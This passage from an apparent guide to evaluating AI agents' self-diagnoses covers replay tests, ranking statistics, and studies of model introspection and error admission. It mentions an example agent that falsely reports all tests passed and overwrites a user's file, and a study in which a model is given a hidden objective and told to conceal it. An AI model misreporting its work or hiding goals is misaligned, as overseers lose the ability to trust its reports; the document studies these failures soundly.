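However, replay is sometimes no better than reading the record at finding the step where the mistake occurred. Pothuru, Setty and Vidra (2026), in *When Failures Propagate*, planted false facts in documents that agents retrieved while answering questions in several steps. In 51 failures where the false fact entered at the second step, a model that read the record named the right step 49% of the time. Repairing one step at a time while keeping the others fixed identified it 59% of the time, a difference that could be due to chance. When the agent could redo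 its later searches after each repair, accuracy fell to 14%. One possible reason is that an agent that can search again can recover even if the repair was in the wrong place. Replay is probably more useful for testing a suspected step than for searching a long session for one.

### A cheap version for ordinary users

Most users can't restore an agent's exact state, but they can often run the task again. To test the date edit, the user needs a copy of the project from before the failed session, the original request, and one sentence containing the correction:

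> These suppliers write the month first.

The user starts ten new sessions, each with a fresh copy of the project, and adds the sentence to the request in five of them. The model and settings should stay the same, and the mistake list should not appear in any of the sessions. The user then runs the same outcome check on each result. If the agent can send emails, spend money or delete shared data, the sessions need a test account that can't affect anything real.

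It makes sense to do the five runs without the correction first. If most of them succeed, the original failure was probably bad luck, and the user can skip the other five. If most fail, the runs with the correction show whether that one fact would have helped.

With so few runs, only a large difference is good evidence. If the correction had no effect and the task succeeded half the time, the two groups would still differ by three or more successes about 11% of the time, and by four or more about 2% of the time. A result of 5/5 against 1/5 is therefore good evidence that the correction helps, while 3/5 against 1/5 is very weak evidence.

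If both groups fail, the user should check whether the agent followed the correction before crossing the mistake off the list. The agent may have ignored the correction, or a second fault may be enough to break the import on its own.

This test is less precise than a replay because it starts from the beginning. It can show that knowing the date order would have helped, but not that the second edit was the decisive step. The extra sentence may also help just by drawing attention to dates. To allow for this, the user can add "Check which date order these suppliers use" to the runs without the correction. If those runs succeed as well, reminding the agent to check the date order was enough, without telling it the answer.

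Some tools save checkpoints during a session. Restarting from the checkpoint just before the edit is closer to a real replay, but only if the tool restores the conversation as well as the files. If it restores only the files, the agent can still read about its failed attempt and the user's complaints, which may change what it does even without the correction.

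## Judging whether the order of the list means anything

A user with time to fix one thing will usually fix whatever the model listed first. So the order matters even when every item is true, and checking each item doesn't test the order.

### Five orders for one session

"Worst first" has no single meaning. Suppose a version of the invoice session contained five confirmed mistakes, and a team had measured each of them in five ways. The figures are invented:

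| Mistake | First step | Times it happened | Time to undo the damage | Causal repair in points | Angry messages from the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never asked about older invoices | 2 | 1 | None | 0 | 0 |
| Switched the date parser to day-first order | 6 | 1 | 10 minutes | +60 | 1 |
| Renamed the amount column | 9 | 2 | 20 minutes | 0 | 4 |
| Said all tests had passed | 11 | 4 | None | 0 | 2 |
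| Overwrote the user's sample file | 14 | 1 | 3 hours | 0 | 1 |

Each column puts a different mistake first. The overwritten file did the most harm, the date parser contributed most to the failure, and the missing question came earliest. The false statement about the tests happened most often, and the renamed column annoyed the user most.

The right criterion depends on what the user plans to do. Someone who wants the import to work needs the mistakes ranked by how much each contributed to the failure, while someone deciding which actions should require permission needs them ranked by harm. Frequency is useful for choosing a standing instruction, and the earliest mistake may show where to restart. Users rarely want mistakes ranked by how annoying they were, but their complaints are in the context and may influence the order anyway, though no study seems to have tested this.

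The contribution column is mostly zeros. An accurate ranking by contribution would put one mistake first and the other four in a tie, but a list numbered from one to five doesn't show the tie.

Researchers who look for a single decisive mistake often choose the earliest error that contributed to the failure. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) defines it as the earliest step that introduced the error responsible for the failure. *TRAJDEBUG* (2026) prompts the model to find an error without which the run could have succeeded, with a warning that the first three steps are often normal exploration. The preferred choice is the first step at which the agent had enough information to act correctly but still made the error. The missing question at step 2 would not qualify under that definition, however early it came, because asking it would not have saved the import.

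### Whether the order is stable

A team can check whether the model gives the same order each time by making several copies of the session as it stood before the request and asking for the ranking once in each copy. If the order changes each time, the team can ignore it. Asking repeatedly in one conversation doesn't work, because the model can read its earlier answer and repeat it.

The copies may also list different mistakes, which makes their orders hard to compare. Comparison is easier if the team first confirms the mistakes and then gives every copy the same set to rank by the same criterion. The team should shuffle the set for each copy. Otherwise, the copies might agree only because they kept the order they were given.

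Kendall's tau (τ) measures how well two orders agree. It looks at every pair of items and asks whether both lists put the same one first. Without ties,

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in reversed order) / all pairs

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exactly opposite ones, and about 0 on average for unrelated ones. Suppose two copies rank the five mistakes like this:

| Position | Copy 1 | Copy 2 |
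|---|---|---|
| 1 | Date parser | Sample file |
| 2 | Sample file | Date parser |
| 3 | Amount column | Amount column |
| 4 | Statement about tests | Older invoices |
| 5 | Older invoices | Statement about tests |

Five items make ten pairs. The copies order two of those pairs differently: the date parser and the sample file, and the statement and the older invoices. They order the other eight the same way, so τ = (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6.

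A τ of 0.6 from a single comparison is weak evidence that the order is stable, because two random orders of five items reach 0.6 or more about 12% of the time. Five copies give ten comparisons, and their average is more informative. The two copies above also put different mistakes first, and the user is most likely to act on the first item. Counting how often each mistake comes first is therefore useful alongside τ.

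A stable order can still be wrong, because a model that always lists mistakes chronologically will get a τ of 1 between repeated rankings, whatever effects the mistakes had. The team can check for this by calculating τ between the model's order and the order of the steps. If it is close to 1 across many sessions, the model is probably listing the mistakes chronologically rather than ranking them.

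### Whether the order is right

Testing whether the order is valid requires comparing it with something the model didn't produce. If the mistakes are ranked by how much they contributed to the failure, the best available measure is the causal repair for each mistake, which takes about 50 continuations for a list of five.

With so few replays of each mistake, small differences between items are mostly noise, so the comparison should use only pairs whose measured effects clearly differ. In the invented session, these are the four pairs that include the date parser. Copy 1 puts all four in the right order and copy 2 gets three right. But all four depend on where the model placed the date parser, and a random ordering would put it first one time in five. A team needs dozens of sessions before it can conclude much about the order. It should also check that the model does better than simple rules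 such as "earliest first" or "latest first".

If the user asked for the mistakes in order of harm, the ranking should be compared with repair times, or with counts if the user asked for order of frequency. Scoring a harm ranking against causal repair would give a good answer a low score.

### Estimating costs from results

No study seems to have compared the full order of a model's mistake list with the measured effects of those mistakes. The closest is *My FAULT* (Zhu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), which tests a training method called FAULT on small Qwen models. In this method, an agent diagnoses its own completed runs, but the results determine how much each type of error counts. The figures below come from a four-billion-parameter model doing household tasks in a text-based game, with at most 30 steps per run.

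When a run ends, the model reads the whole record and is told whether the run succeeded. It then reports up to five errors, "most important first". For each error, it chooses a type from a fixed table, names the step, and quotes a passage from that step. A program rejects any error whose quotation does not appear word for word in the step. This catches invented quotations, but a genuine quotation can still come from a step where nothing went wrong.

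The model also rates each error as minor, major or fatal. FAULT does not use these ratings to set penalties, and its formula has no term for the order of the list. It estimates the cost of each error type by comparing eight attempts at the same task. For each attempt, *x*ₖ is the number of errors of type *k* per step, and *p* is the chance of success:

log(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α + β₁*x*₁ + β₂*x*₂ + … + β_K*x*_K

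Here α depends on how easy the task is, and each β measures how the odds of success change with one type of error. If attempts with more errors of a type fail more often than other attempts at the same task, its β is negative and FAULT gives it a cost. FAULT scales these costs proportionally so that the largest is 1, and gives any type with a positive β a cost of 0. Tasks on which all eight attempts had the same result don't contribute to the estimate.

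These figures measure what Zhu and colleagues call "predictive associations", not causal effects. For example, an agent that can't find the lettuce may keep returning to cupboards it has already searched. Those return visits will be associated with failure even if the agent failed because it never looked on the right table.

The costs also changed during training. Forgetting which places it had already searched had zero cost in the first estimate but the highest cost of any type in the next. In a version that kept using the initial costs, the rank correlation between those costs and new estimates fell from 0.63 to −0.07, so the two orders had become unrelated. Some of this comes from a change in how the researchers scaled the costs. Even so, costs estimated for one agent may not hold for the next version.

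### How well FAULT finds the decisive step

FAULT asks for three diagnoses of each run and turns them into a penalty for each step. A step gets a larger penalty if its errors are of a serious type or if more of the diagnoses report them. The earliest step with a serious error gets 1.5 times its normal weight. The order therefore combines estimated severity, agreement between repeated diagnoses, and how early the error occurs.

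To test it, Zhu and colleagues had another model, Qwen3.8-Max, read 300 failed training runs without seeing the penalties. In each, it marked the earliest step whose correction would most likely have turned the failure into a success. They looked up where FAULT had ranked that step, allowing an error of one step either way. A step ranked first scores 1, second 1/2, third 1/3, and so on. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores.

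FAULT scored 0.494, compared with 0.266 for a random order. This score doesn't mean that FAULT usually ranked the marked step second. With the one-step allowance, it ranked the step first in 34.1% of runs, compared with 9.9% for a random order. It gave its largest penalty to exactly the marked step in 82 of the 300 runs.

The order clearly contains information, but it was checked against another model's opinion. Nobody replayed the runs to see whether correcting the marked step would have helped. When the researchers had 48 runs labelled again, the new label was within one step of the old one only 75% of the time, so even a perfect method could not have matched both sets of labels.

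The score also reflects the whole method. Zhu and colleagues first fine-tuned the model on about 2,700 diagnoses written by GPT-5.6 Sol, and the error table, quotation checks, repeated diagnoses and estimated costs may also have contributed. An ordinary assistant asked for its worst mistake lacks this training and the rest of the method.

Before the main training began, the researchers separately tested the fine-tuned model's diagnoses on 200 runs it had not seen. Measured against GPT-5.6 Sol's diagnoses, its precision on broad error types was 0.81 and its recall was 0.56. It placed the dominant error within two steps of GPT-5.6 Sol's choice only 48% of the time, below their 60% target. The 48% figure is probably the closest to what a user wants from "worst first", and it suggests that the model was better at naming kinds of error than at finding the one that mattered most. A larger model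 might do better.

One successful run shows how an incorrect item can enter the ranking. The agent had to heat a tomato and put it on a side table. It tried to heat the tomato before reaching the microwave, tried again, and later tried after shutting the tomato inside, but none of these attempts worked. The agent then assumed the tomato was hot, examined it, found it was cold, and heated it properly.

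FAULT put 89% of the penalty on the three failed attempts, which seems right, but it put another 10% on the examination that led the agent to correct itself. The diagnosis may have referred to the false belief the agent held just before it looked. Either way, a user who read "wasted a step examining the tomato" and told the agent to stop checking would have prevented the correction that saved the run.

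The researchers never used the model's severity ratings as weights for comparison, so the study doesn't show that estimated costs are better than the model's own ranking. Updating the costs also seems to have made little difference. The full method solved 122 of 134 test tasks and a version that kept the initial costs solved 120, although the versions also differed in another setting and each result comes from one training run.

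### Having a separate critic rank the causes

A team without hundreds of runs could instead ask a model for several explanations and have a separate critic rank them. *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (Ma, Chu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that does this, SAGE, which runs research experiments and writes papers about them. When an experiment fails, SAGE uses one prompt to ask a model for three to five possible causes, each with evidence from the record and a proposed fix. It asks again if the causes are all of one kind or if any lacks concrete evidence.

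The critic has a separate prompt that instructs it to be sceptical. It checks each explanation against its evidence and scores its severity from 0 to 1. A score below 0.4 means the result is acceptable, and 0.8 or more means a fatal flaw. A fixed rule then uses the highest-scoring cause to decide whether the system should adjust the method, redesign the experiment or normally abandon the hypothesis. Experiments that produce no measurements go to a separate repair process first.

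SAGE produced real measurements for 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 for the same system without this procedure. This difference can't show how much the ranking helped, because the simpler system also lacked other parts of the recovery process, and two of its failures came from unrelated technical faults.

Ma and colleagues also removed parts of the procedure one at a time and had Claude Opus 4.8 score the resulting papers out of 10:

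| Version | Lowest to highest score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 5–8 |
| Without the separate critic | 5–7 |
| With only one explanation | 3–7 |
| Without the whole procedure | 0–6 |

These results don't isolate the benefit of the critic either. They give only the lowest and highest scores, and removing the critic lowered the highest by one point. The scoring rules let the judge add or subtract a point at its discretion, so that difference could come from one judgement about one paper. The full system's range also conflicts with the topic-by-topic results, in which one paper scored 4 and one topic produced no paper. In any case, the judge scored the papers, and a good paper doesn't prove that the critic ranked the right cause first.

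SAGE is another case where stability is weak evidence of accuracy. Moving the severity cut-offs up or down by 0.05 changed none of 26 decisions, but Ma and colleagues explain that the critic's scores clustered well away from the cut-offs, at 0.72 for design problems and between 0.95 and 1 for faults in the method or code. The critic was in effect sorting causes into a few groups, so the difference between a 0.96 and a 0.98 shouldn't be given much weight.

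### Mistakes that interact

Some failures have no correct ranking, even with perfect measurements. If the date parser and the currency field would each break the import, for example, replays that correct one at a time make both look harmless. The opposite can happen too. Suppose that in another session the agent deletes a backup and later overwrites the original file, and the user loses the data only because it did both. These are the results of correcting the two mistakes in each session:

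| Correction | Either mistake causes the failure | Only both together cause the failure |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Fails | Fails |
| First only | Fails | Succeeds |
| Second only | Fails | Succeeds |
| Both | Succeeds | Succeeds |

In the backup session, correcting either mistake prevents the loss, so each seems responsible for all of it. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) describes this kind of failure and shows that measuring one step at a time can give effects that add up to about twice the total effect, or to almost nothing, depending on what happens at the other step.

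It recommends the Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a shared result. The method averages how much each correction adds to the ones before it, across every order in which the team could make them. In the import session, correcting the date parser adds nothing if done first and 100 points if done second, so its value is 50. The currency field's value is also 50. These values add up to the total effect, which makes them a better summary than separate replays.

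However, the Shapley values in the backup session are also 50 and 50. In that session, correcting either mistake adds 100 points, and correcting the remaining one adds nothing. The user therefore needs to fix only one mistake there, but both in the other session. They can't work out which situation they are in from a ranking or from Shapley values.

Interactions between errors may be common. *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) argues that failures in complex tasks often come from several errors that compound, so it looks for a set of contributing steps instead of a single one. A step belongs in the set only if its error contributed to the failure and the agent did not correct it later.

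A user can ask the model which of the confirmed mistakes would have caused the failure alone, which mattered only in combination, and which made no difference. The answer may still be wrong, but it allows for ties and identifies combinations to test. For two suspected mistakes, the team can run the task from the beginning with neither corrected, with only the first corrected, with only the second corrected, and with both corrected. Running each version five times takes 20 runs. For this test, starting over is often easier than resuming partway through, because an agent that resumes before the first mistake may never reach the second.

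## Judging the reasons the model gives for its mistakes

Knowing that a mistake caused the failure doesn't explain why the agent made it, and the best fix may depend on the reason. Suppose the user has confirmed that the switch to day-first dates was wrong and now asks the agent why it made that edit. It answers:

> An old test file contained the date 25/03/2026, so I assumed all the suppliers wrote the day first. I was also too focused on getting the first test to pass.

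The user can check some of this answer, but not all of it:

| Claim | How to check it |
|---|---|
| The test file contained 25/03/2026 | Open the file |
| That date led the agent to choose day-first order | Change the date and see whether the agent still makes the edit |
| The agent was too focused on the first test | No direct check |

If the agent opened the file just before changing the parser, anyone reading the record could have linked the date to the edit. So the agent may have inferred its explanation from the record, despite using the first person. "Too focused" sounds more like a report of the process that produced the edit, which is the kind of claim Edwards's argument counts against. But the agent could have inferred that too, if the record shows it running the first test repeatedly.

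Giving another model the same record can help test whether the agent's explanation draws on anything beyond that record, which its wording can't show. If the other model can explain or predict the agent's behaviour equally well, there is no reason to think the agent drew on anything else. If the agent consistently does better, it may have what researchers call privileged access, which is information about its own processing that an outside observer lacks. An explanation inferred from the record can still be correct and useful, but it deserves no extra trust for coming from the agent that made the mistake.

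### Turning a reason into a prediction

Nobody can look up the true cause of a model's mistake, so researchers usually score an explanation by whether its predictions hold. If a detail in the prompt caused the error, changing that detail should make the error less common.

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) applied this test to thousands of unexpected answers, most of them to prompts from real conversations. In one case, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a script containing the function randomNum(max, min). The function takes a random whole number from 0 up to one less than *max* and adds *min*, so randomNum(10, 2) returns a number from 2 to 11. Gemma usually traced these steps correctly but then gave the range as 2 to 9.

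The model made this error in 26 of 30 answers. Renaming the parameters to *a* and *b*, which didn't change how the function worked, reduced that to 1 of 30. With the names "upper" and "lower", the error rate was about 57%. The tests ruled out the surrounding animation code, so blaming it would have been wrong. The explanation "the parameter names misled me" is therefore well supported as a claim about what in the prompt mattered, but not as a description of what happened inside the model.

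A plausible reason can fail this test. In another case, a user asked Gemma what goals people set on the streaming site Twitch, without naming a channel, and Gemma called a tool to look up the goals of the channel "xqc". That name appeared in the prompt as the default setting of an unrelated tool. When the researchers changed the default, Gemma stopped choosing xqc, so it had been copying the setting. The choice could easily have been explained as a well-known example, since xQc is a famous streamer.

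Tools that inspect the model's internal activity don't yet solve the problem. Across the whole test, none of three such tools helped Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro predict the effects of prompt changes better than they could from the transcript alone. In one case, a tool described Gemma as thinking of famous streamers, which made Opus less likely to predict the effect of changing the default.

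A team can use similar replays to test the reason the invoice agent gave. It changes the date to 03/25/2026 before the agent opens the test file, and runs placebo replays with the original date. It then checks whether the agent repeats the mistake, not whether the task succeeds. If the agent switches to day-first order equally often in both groups, the date was probably not the reason.

Some of a model's behaviour may have no reason that a person could usefully state. Karvonen and colleagues left out cases in which a tiny change in wording altered the model's answer for no apparent reason, such as when the main character of its story changed from Sarah to Anna. If a user asked the model why it chose Sarah, it would probably still give a reason.

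### Whether a model explains itself better than another model can

Some of the best evidence for privileged access comes from Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*. They asked 18 models questions with two possible answers, such as whether a patient had heart disease, and had each model explain its answer. Five other models then predicted, both with and without the explanation, how that model would answer for a similar patient who differed in one or two details.

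If *A* is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *B* is the share with it, the score is

(*B* − *A*)/(1 − *A*)

An explanation's score is the fraction of the possible improvement in accuracy that it produced. For example, an explanation that raises accuracy from 70% to 80% scores 0.10/0.30, or about 33%. The models' explanations scored between 11% and 37%, so they contained useful information about how the models made decisions.

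To test for privileged access, Mayne and colleagues replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These are the average scores for the three leading models in each family:

| Family | Model's own explanation | Explanation from another family |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |
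| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |

In every family, the models' own explanations were better than those from another family, and none of the differences is likely to be due to chance. The Gemma models don't write separate reasoning before they answer, so access to earlier reasoning can't explain their advantage. But the other family's explanations provided 88% to 95% of the benefit, so for most purposes a user could have asked a different model why the first one had answered as it did.

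Some explanations were badly misleading. For about 6% to 15% of explanations, depending on the model, all five predictors were wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue into four men instead of steering it into four women, and explained that it would not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it steered the car into the men.

Other experiments have found no advantage when a model predicts its own behaviour. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict whether a change to a prompt would alter a model's behaviour. One version of each model learned from about 24,000 examples of its own behaviour, and another learned from the same number of examples of the other model's. Each model predicted the other's behaviour as well as the other model predicted its own.

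*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) reports the opposite. After training, models explained their own internal processing better than other models could, including more capable ones. Karvonen and colleagues note that this work found the advantage with the same Qwen and Llama models, but in a narrower test where the researchers planted a hint in the prompt. They suggest that the effect may be fragile, or that their own more varied examples require more training before it appears.

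*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of research on agents, also calls the evidence mixed. It describes an experiment by Binder and colleagues in which a trained model predicted its own behaviour in hypothetical situations better than a second model trained on the same behaviour. But when Song and colleagues asked models whether sentences were grammatical, a model's answers correlated with its own word probabilities no more strongly than with another model's.

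In *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025), models wrote a sentence and then judged whether their temperature had been high or low. Temperature is a setting that controls how random a model's choice of words is. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence alone, which is possible because a strange sentence suggests a high temperature to any reader. According to a survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), models judged their own temperature no more accurately than another model's.

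Even if a model has a real advantage in explaining its own decisions, the advantage might not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes research suggesting that models predict similar models better than dissimilar ones, and that a model predicts itself well because no other model is more similar to it. Mayne and colleagues compared models only with models from other families, so similarity could also explain their result, and a closely related model might have explained the decisions just as well.

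Lindsey tested Claude models more directly. He added the pattern of internal activity for a concept, such as writing in capital letters, and asked the model whether it noticed anything unusual. In some trials it named the concept. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the model might only be able to tell that something is odd. They used prompts to push four open models towards a concept without tampering with their internal activity, and the models often reported tampering anyway. They could not run this test on the Claude model that Lindsey used, so they have not ruled out that it can do better.

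Researchers also examined experiments in which a model learns to predict labels calculated from its internal activity. Simple classifiers given only the words of the input did as well as the models. When the researchers made the labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models' accuracy fell almost to what they would have scored by always choosing the most common label.

None of these experiments examined why an agent made a mistake several hours into a session. Any advantage a model has in explaining its own behavior seems too small to justify believing its reason over a well-supported one from another reader of the record. If a second model gives the same reason without having seen the agent's explanation, the agent could also have inferred that reason from the record.

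### Detailed self-criticism from an inaccurate model

A model can explain an error thoughtfully without being good at the task. In *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?*, Brianne Lee (2026) gave six models three handwritten exam answers to the questions "What is happiness? Are you happy?". The writers were 17, 28 and 45, and the models had to match each answer to an age and gender and state their confidence.

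Lee chose answers that went against the usual expectations. The 17-year-old wrote formally about the many interpretations of happiness, while the 45-year-old wrote about wanting ice hockey season tickets. In 603 sessions, Lee then revealed the correct ages and asked the model what had led to its choices. She counted the explanations that contained "stereotype" or a related word.

| Model | Accuracy with no background information | Average confidence | Explanations that mentioned stereotyping |
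|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 94% | 67% | 18 of 96 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 76% | 87% | 10 of 52 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 63% | 64% | 16 of 114 |
| Grok 4.5 | 35% | 73% | 5 of 113 |
| GPT-4o | 25% | 86% | 2 of 114 |
| DeepSeek V4 | 23% | 88% | 68 of 114 |

DeepSeek V4 mentioned stereotyping far more often than any other model, and 108 of its 114 explanations began by thanking the user. It also had the lowest accuracy and the highest confidence when it was given the answers without information about where they came from. Random guessing would have been right 33% of the time.

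The results don't establish Lee's conclusion that such explanations are better understood as plausible text than as an account of how the model reached its judgement. DeepSeek's diagnosis may well have been true, since it attributed the 17-year-old's answer to one of the adults in 38 of 42 sessions. A model that relies heavily on stereotypes would do badly on these texts, and stereotyping would then be the correct explanation for its mistakes.

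The comparison between models is also rough. Counting a word doesn't show whether the model was criticising itself, although the passages Lee read were self-critical. The models explained correct choices as well as wrong ones, and Claude Fable 5 usually matched all three answers correctly, so it had far fewer mistakes to admit. Three texts on one topic can't show how often any of this happens, and the signed originals are lost, so nobody can check the ages against them.

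The study does show that you can't judge a model's judgement by how much it criticises itself. DeepSeek criticised itself fluently and GPT-4o hardly ever mentioned stereotyping, yet GPT-4o was almost as inaccurate and overconfident. DeepSeek's more specific reasons would be easy to test. One reason it gave was that it had treated enthusiasm for sport and a grammatical slip as signs of a teenager. Lee could remove the mention of hockey or correct the grammar and see whether DeepSeek still gives the 17-year-old the same answer.

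### When "I didn't know" may be wrong

After a mistake, an agent will often write that it was unaware of some fact. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, found cases where this explanation would be doubtful. They had gpt-oss-20b collect a key, open a door and reach a goal in a small text grid, which it could see in full at every step.

In three decisions the researchers examined, the agent tried to walk into a wall. They then showed the model the same grid in a separate run and asked whether the cell in that direction was a wall. Each time, it correctly answered that it was. If the agent had said it made one of these moves because it didn't know about the wall, that explanation would have been hard to reconcile with the model's answer.

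However, these cases don't prove that the agent was using this information when it moved. A direct question draws the model's attention to the wall, and the model may have worked out the answer only then, as Okcu and colleagues acknowledge. There are also only three cases.

A larger set of measurements further supports the idea. The researchers interrupted the model's reasoning at many points, made it choose a move, and separately asked it six questions about the current state of the grid. In 161 cases, its preferred move changed from good to bad, and in 66 of those, all six answers stayed correct. The model could still have been wrong about something the researchers didn't ask, but it made many of its bad choices without an obvious error about the grid.

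If the invoice agent writes that it didn't know the suppliers' date order, the user can open a new session with the pre-edit files and ask which order the suppliers use. If the model answers correctly, a lack of information is probably not the whole explanation. The agent may have had the files it needed but no reason to check them.

The model's written reasoning is better evidence than a later explanation, but it has limits. In the grid experiment, the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the reasoning, so the rest of the text may mostly have justified a choice the model had already made. The text could still affect the choice, though. When the researchers inserted a sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct, the model usually switched to that move. A user who can read the reasoning should therefore look for the point where the plan first changed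 rather than rely on the summary just before the action.

### Training models to report what influenced them

Models commonly attribute a mistake to something the agent read, such as a search result or the user's own remark. Without special training, they can be very poor at judging whether it affected what they did. Karvonen and colleagues gave two Qwen models online posts about personal disputes, with the user's opinion added, and then asked each model whether its verdict would have changed without that opinion. Qwen3-8B always answered yes and the much larger Qwen3.5-397B always answered no, whether or not the opinion had made a difference.

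Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested whether training can correct this. They gave models factual questions along with a suggested answer, and required each reply to end with a line naming the information the model had relied on, or "none". To find out whether a suggestion had mattered, they removed it and asked the question four more times. When a model had adopted the suggested answer, the suggestion counted as influential if the model gave that answer at most once without it, and as not influential if the model still gave it at least three times.

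When a suggestion had influenced them, nine of eleven leading models acknowledged its influence in only 1% to 31% of cases. GPT-5 mini did so in 71% of cases, but it also reported being influenced by 65% of the suggestions that had made no difference. If an agent doesn't list the user's remark as a cause of its mistakes, that is weak evidence that the remark had no effect.

The training method, CREDIT, keeps the model's own replies but replaces the final line with the correct one, based on the repeated questions. Zhou and colleagues used it on four small open models. Their omission rate is the share of influential suggestions that a model left out, so it doesn't measure how often a model leaves a mistake off a list. Their false-attribution rate is the share of suggestions with no measured influence that the model credited anyway.

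| Model | Omissions before | Omissions after | False attributions before | False attributions after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 100% | 14% | 1% | 14% |
| Qwen3-14B | 19% | 6% | 21% | 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 66% | 7% | 14% | 20% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 56% | 19% | 19% | 12% |

This is a substantial improvement, although false attributions rose in two of the models. Qwen3-8B had made very few before training because it nearly always wrote "none". Gains also appeared on larger sets of questions, so the results don't depend on the one small test in the table.

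When a model gives a wrong answer that the user has just suggested, the suggestion is the obvious explanation. The cause is harder to judge when the model might have given the same answer anyway. Zhou and colleagues score these cases by averaging the model's accuracy on suggestions that influenced its answer and on those that didn't, so guessing scores 50%. On answers that agreed with the suggestion, training raised Qwen3-8B's score from 49% to 77%. The trained model is clearly better than guessing, but it is still wrong often enough to matter.

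Training a model to mention the influence in its reasoning did not fully carry over to the final line that the user sees. On the same measure, one version of Qwen3-8B scored 74% in its reasoning but only 50% in the final line. The skill also transferred unevenly between types of information. Training Qwen3-8B only on user suggestions lowered its score on information from tools from 72% to 53%, because it had learned to credit either the user or nothing. Even the full training, which covered four types of information, barely helped with notes in the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer gives the model.

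That unevenness would matter in an agent session, where a mistake could come from a file, a tool result, a standing instruction or an earlier message. Zhou and colleagues tested short factual answers, not long sessions, and they don't claim that the trained models introspect. The models may have learned which kinds of question and suggestion tend to accompany a changed answer. That could still be useful if the pattern holds in the sessions where people rely on it.

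Training models to write full explanations has worked less well. It can make the explanations sound more like proper diagnoses without making them more reliable. In Karvonen and colleagues' study, one version of Qwen3-8B learned from explanations written by a stronger model, as FAULT's fine-tuned diagnoser did. It became no better at judging whether a hint had affected its answer. Qwen3.5-397B learned from its own investigations and improved at this from 59% to 68%. On more varied behaviour, the trained models' explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the explanations contained confident, specific claims that were often wrong.

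### Training models to admit false answers

In *Spilling the Beans*, Li, Phuong and Tan (2026) trained GPT-4.1 to admit errors but did not ask it to explain them. They used 385 school-level questions, each appearing once with a correct answer and once with a false one. In every example, the user then asked whether the answer was true, and the model replied honestly. Since half the answers were correct, the model could not just learn to confess every time.

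The researchers then gave the model tasks such as booking flights, with a secret objective in its instructions and an order not to reveal it. In one task, the secret objective was to book only American Airlines, even though its flights cost far more. After the task, they asked the model whether it had hidden goals. They scored its admissions with F1, which combines precision and recall:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

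The original model never admitted to a hidden objective, so its F1 was 0. After training on 770 examples, its average F1 was 0.98. The trained model claimed to have a hidden objective in at most 1% of cases where it had none. It revealed 28% to 100% of the objectives' details, depending on the task.

Training on simple factual questions carried over to tasks lasting 20 to 150 turns, which is impressive. But the hidden objective was written in the model's instructions, so the model only had to disclose text it could still read. The test measured whether the model admitted having the objective, regardless of whether it had acted on it.

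This kind of training might lead a model to list more of the errors it can already recognise, such as the false claim that all tests had passed. It is less likely to help the model find errors it has missed. It also gives the model no practice in explaining errors, because the training replies only confirm or deny that the previous answer was true.

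## Turning the list into a change and checking that it helps

Once a user has confirmed a mistake, the agent can correct the work right away, the user can write a rule for later sessions, or the user can save the list and see whether the mistake happens again. In the invoice session, correcting the date parser changes a file, so the fix lasts. The admission that the parser was wrong stays in the conversation, so an agent that starts another import tomorrow won't have it. Saved lists don't help that agent either until somebody turns them into a change.

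According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, every session of the coding tool Claude Code starts with a fresh context, but two things carry over. One is CLAUDE.md, a file of instructions the user writes. The other is auto memory, notes Claude writes from the user's corrections and preferences. A false admission could presumably end up in those notes, so it is worth reading them after a session full of complaints.

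An instruction file also helps within a long session. *How Claude Code Uses CLAUDE.md and Memory* (2025) explains that when the software summarizes a conversation to shorten it, it reloads the project's main CLAUDE.md, but the summary may omit a correction that the user only typed into the chat.

### Correcting the work at once

A model that can identify its mistake can't necessarily fix it. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, Li (2026) gave three older models 500 school maths problems and collected their wrong solutions. Li asked each model whether its solution was correct and, in a separate request, told it to check the solution and fix any errors. A third request also named the step where the model itself had located the error.

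| Model | Wrong solutions | Recognised as wrong | Corrected | Corrected when told the step it had blamed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 168 | 81.5% | 26.8% | 15.5% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 148 | 10.1% | 29.1% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 30 | 56.7% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

Claude 3 Haiku corrected more solutions than it recognised as wrong, presumably by solving the problem again. Li concludes that naming the step hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat corrected eight solutions with that hint and five without it. Li also argues that stronger models make deeper errors that are harder to correct. But the evidence for this is DeepSeek-Chat's 30 wrong solutions, which are too few to show that it really corrects a smaller share than the other two models.

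Li doesn't report how often the models blamed the right step, and the hints may have hurt two of them by pointing to the wrong one. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023) supports this explanation. It found that models told where a mistake actually was gained more from corrections than they lost by changing right answers to wrong ones. The user should therefore check the record to confirm which step failed before asking the agent to repair it.

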